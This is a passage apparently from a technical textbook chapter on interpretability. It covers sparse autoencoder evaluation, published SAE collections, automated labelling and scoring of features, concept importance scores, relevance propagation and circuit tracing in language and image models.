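A low L0 isn't a goal in itself, because an SAE can achieve it without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 by having a separate direction for each activation. Cunningham and colleagues found that error fell smoothly as they allowed more active features, with no bend in the curve, so there may not be a "correct" number of features for a token.

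Variance explained measures reconstruction. It is 1 minus the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Some papers divide by the squared length of h instead, and this can make the same error look smaller. In the example, the error was under 9% of the squared length. If the average activation is (1.0, 0.5), as for the random sentences in the TCAV example, the error is 24% of the squared distance from the average.

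Delisle and Tan show how misleading variance explained can be in a real model. Language models often produce massive activations, in which a few entries are enormous for certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance as a result. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share w of the variance, then

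FVU outside that direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The differences between ordinary sentences probably lie outside that direction, so the 99.96% figure is a poor measure of whether the SAEs captured them.

Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error elsewhere by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models they tested. Leaving out the first token sometimes helps too. It reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. A user comparing SAEs should therefore check which tokens and directions the score includes.

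The third measure tests how replacing the activation with its reconstruction affects the model's behaviour. The user runs the rest of the model and records the increase in its next-token prediction loss. In the two-number version of this test, the joy logit fell from 2.8 to 1.04. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or 0.47.

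Many papers convert the increase into a percentage of loss recovered:

(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "with zeros" means setting the activation to zero. This baseline is very weak for the residual stream, because zeroing it destroys everything the model has computed up to that layer. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on this scale. But with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its compute. The second figure gives a much better sense of the damage.

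McDougall and colleagues found that FVU was roughly the same for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs, but the increase in loss was consistently larger for the residual stream. So variance explained can't replace the behavioural test, even within one set of SAEs. They trained some of their SAEs with a short final stage that also penalised changes in the model's output probabilities. Someone explaining a single prediction can use ICE's simpler check of whether the prediction stays the same.

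Even good scores on all three measures wouldn't show that the features are the ones the model uses. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which SAEs generally fail to fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. McDougall and colleagues say there is still no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality.

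### The runs of 2023 and 2024

Two papers in autumn 2023 established the method for language models. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. A typical SAE had twice as many features as the activation vector had entries, and training on 5 to 50 million activations took less than an hour on one GPU. The features scored higher on an automated measure of interpretability than neurons or the directions from PCA and ICA, but the advantage had nearly disappeared by the last layer. One feature fired on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the logit for a following "s".

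Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using that many because more data made the features look sharper. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. A dictionary with 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. No single neuron responded to Arabic script the way this feature did. Only 25% of the feature's weakest activations were on Arabic script, compared with 98% of its strong ones.

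These models were tiny, and the next step was to test the method on commercial ones. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found many features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and deception. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features, but according to Gao and colleagues only 12 million were alive.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI then trained a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 with 40 billion tokens. They found that error fell predictably as they added features or allowed more to be active at once. Their fit to this trend was much better when they assumed that some error would always remain. This may be because activations contain unstructured noise that no reasonable dictionary could capture.

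### SAEs available now

Most users don't need to train an SAE, because several groups have published collections for open models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five of them, including its own for the chat versions of Qwen3:

| Collection | Language models | Where the SAEs apply | Selection rule | Main training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
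| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, feed-forward | TopK | Public |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, feed-forward | JumpReLU | Google's own |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, feed-forward | JumpReLU | Google's own |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | TopK | Qwen's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Chat versions of Qwen3 | Residual stream, attention, feed-forward | JumpReLU | Public |

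Gemma Scope 2 covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features. Four layers per model also have other sizes, including dictionaries of a million features for the residual stream. The release also includes repeat runs of a few SAEs with different random seeds. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven models, with dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features and an L0 of 50 or 100. Six of the seven are base models, so anyone explaining a chat model should check that the SAE matches it.

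Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders and crosscoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder uses a sparse set of features to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, so it approximates a step of computation instead of reconstructing a single activation. A crosscoder uses one shared set of features to reconstruct activations from several layers or several models. Both help researchers trace how features influence each other across layers.

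Producing a full collection of SAEs takes a lot of compute and storage. To build the original Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2, Google DeepMind used about 15% of the compute it had taken to train the 9-billion-parameter model and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or roughly 22 million gigabytes (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). Training one SAE on one layer takes far less, as the Pythia runs showed.

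Using a published collection still takes some storage. An SAE has an encoder direction and a decoder direction for every feature, so it contains about 2 × the number of features × the number of entries in the activation. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, this is 2 × 81,920 × 5,120, or about 839 million numbers per layer. At two bytes each, the SAE for one layer takes 1.7 gigabytes. The SAEs for all 64 layers contain about 54 billion numbers, twice as many as the language model, so it makes sense to download only those for the layers one plans to study.

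Even with a ready-made SAE, a long conversation produces too many active features to examine. A reply of 351 tokens with an L0 of 128 gives almost 45,000, counted token by token, and many of them are for particular words or punctuation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reduces this to 128 by averaging the model's activations over a whole turn and training the SAE on the averages. Properties that last throughout the turn, such as topic or tone, remain in the average, while details of individual tokens mostly cancel out.

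They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen-2.5, using BatchTopK and 32,768 features. The public chat dataset gave 1.58 million turn averages, compared with 266 million token activations, and training took about an hour and a half on four H100 GPUs. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, while the ordinary SAE had active features for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake.

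The researchers chose that example by hand, so their larger comparison is better evidence. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a summary of each turn and asked which list of feature descriptions covered it more fully. It preferred the turn-averaged list to the ordinary SAE's strongest features 79.7% of the time. But when it used the descriptions to pick the right turn out of ten, it was right 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) attributes this advantage to the ordinary SAE's features for specific words and phrases in the text.

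The two kinds of SAE aren't interchangeable. When Der and colleagues applied the turn-averaged SAE to single tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the activations' squared length, which is worse than predicting zero every time. They also trained a nested SAE on both tokens and averages. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as the two specialised SAEs, but its features described whole turns less completely. For now, a turn-averaged SAE seems best for finding what is unusual about a long reply, and an ordinary one for finding the words responsible.

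## Working out what a concept or feature means

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered, unnamed directions. To name one, a user can look at what activates it or how it affects the output. Most labels come from the first method, which can take very little compute or many calls to a large language model.

### Words, passages and written labels

The method that takes the least effort ranks words by how strongly they activate a concept. For the concept (0.6, 0.8) in the two-number classifier, the list might start with "thrilled", "furious" and "unbelievable", which would suggest intensity. Simulatability studies have compared such lists with written labels. The main weakness of these lists is that they leave out context. For example, a list headed by "bank" doesn't show whether the concept is about rivers or money.

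Reading the passages that activate a feature most strongly shows the context in which it fires. To find them, the user runs the model on a large sample of text, records the feature's activation at every token and sorts the results. A rare feature may never fire if the sample lacks the right kind of text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, but only 1% never fired on text closer to the SAE's training data.

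A set of 131,000 features is too large for people to label by reading passages, so most projects ask a language model to write the labels. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. They estimate that this costs $200 per million features.

For one feature, the passages included "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The model's label was roughly "prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal". The researchers then gave the label to a scoring model and asked which of five new passages would activate the feature. It selected "We needed to go back", "The term 'regression' was" and "game species were driven", but not a passage about a baritone or one about "students entering". Read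 literally, the label also covers "entering", so the scoring model's answers depended on how broadly it applied the label.

Labels can also be too similar to be useful. Poché and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 nano to label 20 concepts from a small Qwen model. The first ten labels included "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". A reader can't tell from these labels whether the four concepts are different or the same.

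Formatting from the prompt can even end up in the label. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, put double angle brackets around the active token in each passage before asking GPT-5 mini for a description. Several of the labels mention the brackets, and one describes the feature as capturing interface words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup".

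### Scoring a label

All three common scores test whether a language model that has read the label can predict the feature's behaviour on other text. Paulo and colleagues estimated the costs below for 100 passages per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model.

| Score | Task for the scoring model | What a good score can hide | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token; the score is the correlation with the real activations | False alarms, because the test usually concentrates on passages where the feature is active | $3,600 to $18,700 |
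| Detection | Decide which passages activate the feature | A label that describes the right kind of passage but the wrong token | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | A label that describes the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature | $676 |

Disagreement between the scores helps show what is wrong with a label. One Gemma feature activates on verbs such as "is" in "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scoring model matched the marked verbs to the label, but linking verbs are so common that the label couldn't separate active passages from inactive ones. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. It had the right subject but didn't specify which part of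 the address activates the feature.

Scores can also change a lot even when the feature and the SAE stay the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text corpus, the random sample of activating passages, the labelling model and the wording of the label. It calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, counting 0.75 or more as good. When only the random sample changed, the result for detection scores was 0.18 on one language model and 0.07 on the other, and for simulation scores it was slightly below zero on both. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier, so reporting only averages can hide this problem.

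Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable score and advise against relying on fuzzing alone, because merely rewording a label changed its fuzzing score substantially. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These results are compatible, since a score can follow human judgement across many features and still be too noisy to rank two of them. The raters also judged how well a label fitted particular passages, which doesn't directly test what the label excludes. It seems sensible to use both detection and fuzzing, and to average over several samples before choosing features by their scores.

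### Labels that exclude too little

A label can be far too broad and still score well if the counterexamples are easy. Suppose a feature fires only on "can't" and its label is "negative contractions". The detection test uses 100 passages containing "can't" and, as counterexamples, 100 random passages, three of which contain "won't" or "don't". A scoring model that applies the label perfectly gets 197 of the 200 right, or 98.5%. If all 100 counterexamples contain "won't" or "don't", the same label scores 50%, no better than guessing.

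Random counterexamples are usually easy to distinguish from text that activates a feature, because most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of text. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead look for sentences that closely resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. They also propose a structured format for explanations, because ordinary labels tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemantic features.

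The label also depends on which passages are used to write it. Many projects show the labelling model only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and often test the label on similar passages. Paulo and colleagues compared this with sampling from the whole range of activation strengths. For one feature, the strongest passages led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. The wider sample also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and a label that covered these raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature seems to depend at least partly on spelling, but the first label described only a meaning.

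But weak activations can obscure a clear pattern. For another feature, a label based on the strongest passages described food and leftovers and scored 0.89 on detection. The label based on the wider sample vaguely described words near prepositions and articles and scored 0.54. On average, labels based on the wider sample did better, though those based on the strongest passages were better for ruling out inactive text.

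Some weak activations may be interference from overlapping directions, as in the pentagon example, so a label may not need to cover them. If a feature matters to a conclusion, it is worth writing one label from each kind of sample and checking how each label's accuracy changes with activation strength.

### Agents that write their own tests

A language model can also test its own label by writing new text, though this takes more computation. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) give GPT-5 the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask for four possible explanations. GPT-5 writes test sentences for each explanation, the software measures the feature's activation on them, and GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation. It can accept more than one if the feature is polysemantic.

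The "can't" example above is based on one of their cases, a feature in Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and automatic labels for many models, described it as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". Test sentences with "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it at all, so the final label covers only the ending of "can't". A test sentence about turning the lock on a door ruled out the ordinary meaning of "lock" for a Gemma feature that responds to locks in program code.

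Han and colleagues measured generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from a label that activate the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. SAGE beat Neuronpedia's method in all 12 combinations of model and layer, scoring 0.67 against 0.12 in one late layer. Predictive accuracy, a version of the simulation score, improved by at most 0.18. The experiment covered only ten features per layer. Each turn used about 26,500 tokens, so SAGE is better suited to a few important features than to a whole dictionary.

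Such tests are especially useful for ambitious labels, such as "reasoning". A feature that is more active on reasoning than on other text may respond only to words that often accompany reasoning. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) check for this by inserting tokens into text and using a language model to search for counterexamples.

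### Training a model to name directions

Two projects from 2026 train a language model to write a label directly from a feature's decoder direction, with no passages in the prompt. Both add the direction to the model's activations while it reads a fixed request for an explanation. (Natural language autoencoders describe whole activations instead of dictionary directions.)

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the later layers of Gemma 3 27B to label SAE features, using 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that had passed a quality filter. On two general sets of unseen features, another language model judged that the new labels agreed with those on Neuronpedia 52.3% and 56.1% of the time. Agreement was 80.5% on low-numbered features, which Matryoshka training makes more general. Before training, agreement was below 3% on all three sets. On a smaller SAE from the same layer, the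 trained model reached between 56.5% and 65.9% agreement without further training.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that matching Neuronpedia's label isn't the same as being correct. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new label was "forever". The token that activated the feature most strongly was always "forever", so the new label was arguably better.

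*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also starts by training a model on Neuronpedia labels, but then uses real activations as feedback. The model generates several labels for a feature, and a second model writes texts from each. The label whose texts produce the highest activation becomes the preferred example, and a plausible label with a clearly lower score becomes the rejected one. After two rounds of training on these pairs, one feature's label changed from "references to naval ships and their specifications" to one about building and commissioning Royal Navy ships. None of the texts written from the old label activated the feature, and all of those written from the new one did.

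In six tests on three language models, SAEExplainer's generative accuracy was 3 to 9 percentage points higher than that of the best competing labels, including some by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a measure of how often unrelated features get similar labels, it scored 3.7%, compared with 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels. But the training reward depends only on the strongest activation among the texts written from a label, so a label that names one powerful trigger and omits the others can get the highest reward. Generative accuracy can miss similar omissions, so it is useful to add a detection test on passages from the whole activation range.

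### What activates a feature and what it does

Someone can accurately describe what triggers a feature and still know little about its effect. Suppose the concept (0.6, 0.8) fires on intense sentences, and the classifier computes its anger logit as twice the second number minus the first. Each unit of the concept then adds 0.4 to the joy logit and 1.0 to the anger logit. The concept could correctly be labeled "intense writing" based on its inputs, or "anger, and to a lesser extent joy" based on its outputs.

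Paulo and colleagues found a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B whose triggers have no simple description, but strengthening it makes the model produce words about reputation. Features with low fuzzing scores showed a slight tendency to be easier to explain by their effects.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read both sides from the weights, without running any text. With eᵢ for the feature's encoder direction and dᵢ for its decoder direction, as before, they calculate for every token in the vocabulary

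input score = eᵢ · (the token's row in the embedding matrix)

output score = dᵢ · (the token's column in the unembedding matrix)

after normalising dᵢ as the model would. The highest input scores show which tokens should switch the feature on, and the highest output scores show which tokens it makes more likely. Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its ten top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its scores are concentrated on few tokens.

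By this standard, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B have a clear output meaning. The share depends on the researchers' cut-offs, but the pattern across layers was stable when they varied them. In Llama 3.1 8B, features with clear input meanings are common in the first layers and almost disappear after the first third of the network, while the share with clear output meanings rises from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. Labels based only on output tokens would therefore miss most of what the early features do.

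To check the output scores, the researchers switched off individual semantic features. The logit of each feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features without a clear token meaning. Other features mainly affect where the next layer's attention goes, and a list of words may be the wrong kind of explanation for them.

### When a concept has no clear name

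Poché and colleagues point out that an unreadable concept can come from a bad model, a bad dictionary or a bad interpretation, and that there is no reliable way yet to tell which. A user can still narrow down the cause by changing one of the three at a time.

The label is the easiest to change. The user can read the passages, try another prompt and another sample, and look at the output tokens. If a clear pattern appears, the problem was in the labelling, as with the angle brackets.

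If the concept is still unclear, the user can keep the model fixed and try a dictionary of another size or type. If a muddled feature separates into several clear ones, the first dictionary was probably the problem. A user who has a guess about the missing concept can test it with a CAV. When the CAV reliably separates new examples but no dictionary feature does, the model contains the information and the dictionary hasn't isolated it. This can happen even when the average label score is high, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.87 for SAEs with partly random components and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

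If different dictionaries and probes all mix the same properties, the model itself is probably mixing them. Its behaviour should then show the same mixing. For example, if the joy classifier can't separate happiness from intensity, it should give furious complaints unusually high joy scores. Even then, the model may be using a consistent property that people have no word for.

The fault can also lie outside all three. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which an emotion classifier's concepts suggest that it confuses fear with sadness. The cause is that two data sources number the emotion classes differently.

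## Measuring how much a concept affects the output

A concept can have an accurate label and a high code without mattering to the prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. A dictionary may need "grass" to rebuild the activations even if the network doesn't use it to recognise the dog. We can measure a concept's importance with the same attribution methods used for words, treating the codes as the inputs and the rest of the network as the model.

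### Four scores for the same two codes

With z for the codes, D for the dictionary and g for the rest of the network, the score to explain is g(zD). The simplest measure multiplies each code by its gradient:

zᵢ × ∂g/∂zᵢ

The gradient alone measures how the output would respond to slightly more of the concept, as in TCAV. Multiplying the gradient by the code also accounts for how much of the concept the input contains.

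Integrated gradients works as it does for words. It integrates the output's gradient along a straight line from baseline codes, usually all zero, to the actual codes. Ablation works like occlusion. It sets one code to zero and records the drop in the output.

Sobol indices, which CRAFT uses, measure variance. The software multiplies each code by its own random number between 0 and 1, runs g, and repeats this many times. The index for concept i is

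E[Var(g | all the other multipliers)] / Var(g)

This is the average share of the output's variance that remains when every multiplier except the i-th is fixed. It includes the effects of the concept's interactions with other concepts.

In the two-number classifier, the concepts (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have codes of 1 and 2 and contribute 2.0 and 0.8 to the joy logit of 2.8. Ablating the second concept leaves the activation (1, 0) and lowers the logit to 2.0, a drop equal to that concept's contribution. Integrated gradients also gives 2.0 and 0.8, because the gradient is constant along the line. The appendix by Fel and colleagues has an extra factor of ½ here, apparently by mistake, since the scores would then add up to only 1.4. The Sobol indices are 0.86 and 0.14, which are each concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of the squared contributions.

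With the plain axes as the dictionary, the same logit splits into 4.4 and −1.6, so an importance score depends on the dictionary as well as the model. The Sobol indices are now 0.88 and 0.12, which are similar to the earlier ones and do not show that the second concept lowers the logit. If a conclusion depends on a concept's importance, it is worth checking it with a second dictionary.

The contributions also depend on the baseline. The average activation for random sentences, (1.0, 0.5), has a code of 0.625 for each of the two original concepts. If we replace codes with these averages instead of zero, the contributions become 0.75 and 0.55. The first concept is then only slightly more important than the second, because its code is closer to the average.

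Users also have to choose which output to explain. In the labelling example, the anger logit is twice the second number minus the first. The sentence's logits are then 2.8 for joy and 1.0 for anger, and the second concept adds 0.8 to joy and 2.0 to anger. If these were the only two classes, ablating the second concept would lower the joy logit but raise the probability of joy from 86% to 95%. To explain why the classifier chose joy over anger, users should therefore attribute the difference between the two logits.

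### When the choice of score stops mattering

Fel and colleagues compared importance scores using three tests adapted from input attribution. C-Deletion removes concepts from most to least important and measures how fast the output falls. C-Insertion starts with all codes at zero and adds concepts back. C-μFidelity removes random sets of concepts and correlates the resulting drop in output with the sum of the removed concepts' scores.

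They proved that four methods are optimal on all three tests when the dictionary is fitted at the penultimate layer, where the remaining step to the logit is linear. The four methods are code × gradient, integrated gradients, ablation and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the concept. They are optimal because they all rank concepts by how much each adds to the logit, and at this layer that amount doesn't depend on the other codes. In the example, deleting the first concept before the second lowers the logit from 2.8 to 0.8 and then to 0. The opposite order lowers it more slowly, from 2.8 to 2.0 and then to 0.

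Sobol indices don't have this guarantee because they ignore signs. If two concepts contribute 1.0 and −1.6 to the logit, Sobol indices would rank the second higher, although deleting it would raise the logit. The theorem's optimality claim is also narrow, because all three tests set codes to zero and, in a linear layer, the four scores measure exactly the effect of doing that. A bad dictionary can therefore pass the tests as easily as a good one.

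At earlier layers, the rest of the network is not linear, so the scores can disagree. Suppose any joy logit above 2 is reduced to 2. The table gives the scores for the first and second concepts.

| Measure | Original joy logit | Joy logit capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code × gradient | 2.0 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.0 and 0.8 | 1.43 and 0.57 |
| Ablation | 2.0 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 0 |
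| Sobol index | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.89 and 0.14 |

The gradient is zero because a small change in either code leaves the output at 2. Ablation assigns the second concept zero importance because the first alone is enough to reach the cap. Only integrated gradients still divides the whole output between the concepts. The Sobol indices add up to slightly more than 1 because they count the interaction between the concepts twice.

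When Fel and colleagues ran their tests on each block of ResNet-50, the importance scores generally became more faithful towards the end of the network. For an earlier layer with thousands of features, it is sensible to shortlist features with a gradient-based score and then ablate them. Ablating them in groups as well can reveal effects that individual ablations miss. If two features each contributed 2.5 to the capped logit, removing either one would change nothing, but removing both would take the output to 0.

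Scores for single inputs can also be combined to describe a class. Fel and colleagues call a concept prevalent if it is often the most important one, and reliable if the network is usually right when that concept is the most important. For ImageNet's "lemon" class, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. When "pile of round, yellow objects" was the most important, the network was right only 40% of the time. The same analysis traced the misclassification of an orange as a lemon to the peel texture, which a class average would not have revealed.

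### Finding the words or pixels behind a concept

A concept's contribution to the output doesn't show what triggered the concept. One way to find out is to occlude words and measure how the concept's code changes, as COCKATIEL does. Another is to trace a single concept's contribution backwards through the network.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, adapt layer-wise relevance propagation for this purpose. The ordinary method passes relevance R from unit j to a lower unit i in proportion to i's share of j's input:

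Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i adds to unit j, and zⱼ is the total of these contributions. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) sets Rⱼ to zero for every unit in a layer except those for the chosen concept, then continues the backward pass. In the joy example, this would keep the second concept's 0.8 and discard the first concept's 2.0. The word scores would then add up to 0.8 if the rules preserve total relevance.

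Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel of an image network (the output of one filter across the picture) as a concept. To find out what a channel represents, they collect the pictures in which it was most relevant to a prediction, rather than those that activated it most. In one network, for example, several channels responded to buttons, whether on a remote control or a laptop. The channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control" and negative relevance for "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts had the opposite pattern. Someone who looked only at activations might have treated all these channels as one concept.

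The method also exposed a shortcut in the "safe" class. A group of channels responded to a watermark across the picture, and setting 20 of them to zero showed that the watermark helped the prediction but wasn't decisive. One of these channels detected watermarks in other classes, including "mop" and "can opener", but the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs. Removing the channel completely could therefore damage predictions that legitimately depend on it.

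In a user study with 25 people per method, participants judged whether a black border had influenced a prediction. With CRP, they recognised 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it hadn't. The figures were 75% and 53% for Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, and 54% and 50% for integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. But participants found CRP's explanations the least clear, and those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident. CRP is also limited by polysemantic channels, whose maps may mix several concepts.

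Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, build the decomposition into the model. Their image networks use B-cos layers, in which each unit computes

(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where w has length 1 and B controls how strongly the unit favours inputs that point in the same direction as w. There are no offsets, so for any particular input the whole stack of layers is equivalent to multiplying by one matrix. An SAE without encoder offsets sits between two of the layers, and the network makes its prediction from the SAE's reconstruction. As a result, the concept contributions add up exactly to the logit, and the pixel contributions add up exactly to each concept's activation.

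This lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% compared with the same B-cos networks without the SAE. Removing concepts in order of their contributions lowered the logit faster than removing them in the order given by plain gradients or Sobol indices, especially at earlier layers. This test is necessary because contributions that add up exactly to the logit don't always predict the effect of removing a concept. The matrix depends on the input, so removing one concept can change the contributions of the others.

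In one example, FaCT explained why a network had labelled a basketball picture "volleyball". Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes. Thirty-eight volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as easier to interpret than individual channels, and pixel maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. FaCT's main drawback is that it needs a B-cos network, so it can't explain an ordinary model already in use.

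*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with named concepts. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model finds them in the pictures. For each attribute that appears often enough, ConEx computes a difference-of-means CAV from the attribute's segments and other segments. It uses the CAV to map where the concept appears in a new picture, then multiplies this map by the relevance of the channels associated with the concept. A region therefore scores highly only if the concept is present and the network used it. The final heatmap weights each concept by how much the class probability falls when the concept's region is blanked out.

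On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.1 for insertion, where higher is better, and 8.5 for deletion, where lower is better. The best of eight heatmap methods scored 58.0 and 9.5. With SHAP in place of relevance propagation, ConEx scored 57.0 for insertion, compared with 47.5 for SHAP alone, so the concept maps seem to account for much of the improvement. In a study of 58 people, participants matched a highlighted concept to the correct set of examples out of five 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% with ACE.

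ConEx can localise concepts only in convolutional networks, not in vision transformers. Like any method that names concepts in advance, it can also miss unexpected ones. GPT-4o is unlikely to list a watermark as an attribute of a safe, for example, so CRP or an unsupervised dictionary is a better choice for finding shortcuts.

### Linking features across layers

An explanation may also need to include the steps between the input and the output. A feature circuit is a graph that shows how features in different layers affect one another and the output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proposed building circuits from interpretable features because earlier circuits consisted of attention heads and neurons, which are often polysemantic.

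Feed-forward blocks make it difficult to measure how much a concept affects the output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain that an SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. Tracing a feature through a block can therefore produce an unmanageably large circuit. Transcoders avoid this problem because their features replace the block's neurons.

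Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to rebuild the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. To explain one output token, they run the language model on the prompt and hold its attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. The effect of one feature on another is then linear:

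edge from s to t = (code of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight of the edge from s to t combines all direct paths from s's decoder directions to t's encoder direction, including those through attention. The edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold, so each edge is a code × gradient attribution. The attribution graph connects the prompt's tokens to features and then to output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%.

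The graph also needs error nodes, which represent the difference between a block's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't explain where the missing part came from. Even a small error can account for much of the output. In the one-feature SAE from the training example, the reconstruction error contributed 1.76 of the joy logit of 2.8, or 63%.

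Error nodes make the replacement's output match the model's exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. Without error nodes, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. In one graph from that model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the traceable share was 37%. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused.

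Training the transcoders also takes a lot of compute. Arora and colleagues use gradients to trace circuits through feed-forward neurons instead, which avoids both this training and the transcoders' reconstruction error. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and graph quality, so it isn't settled which units are better to use.

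### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or identified Texas first.

The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to features that promote the word "Austin". A second path led from "capital" to features for naming a capital. A more direct path also led from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both the two-step method and a shortcut.

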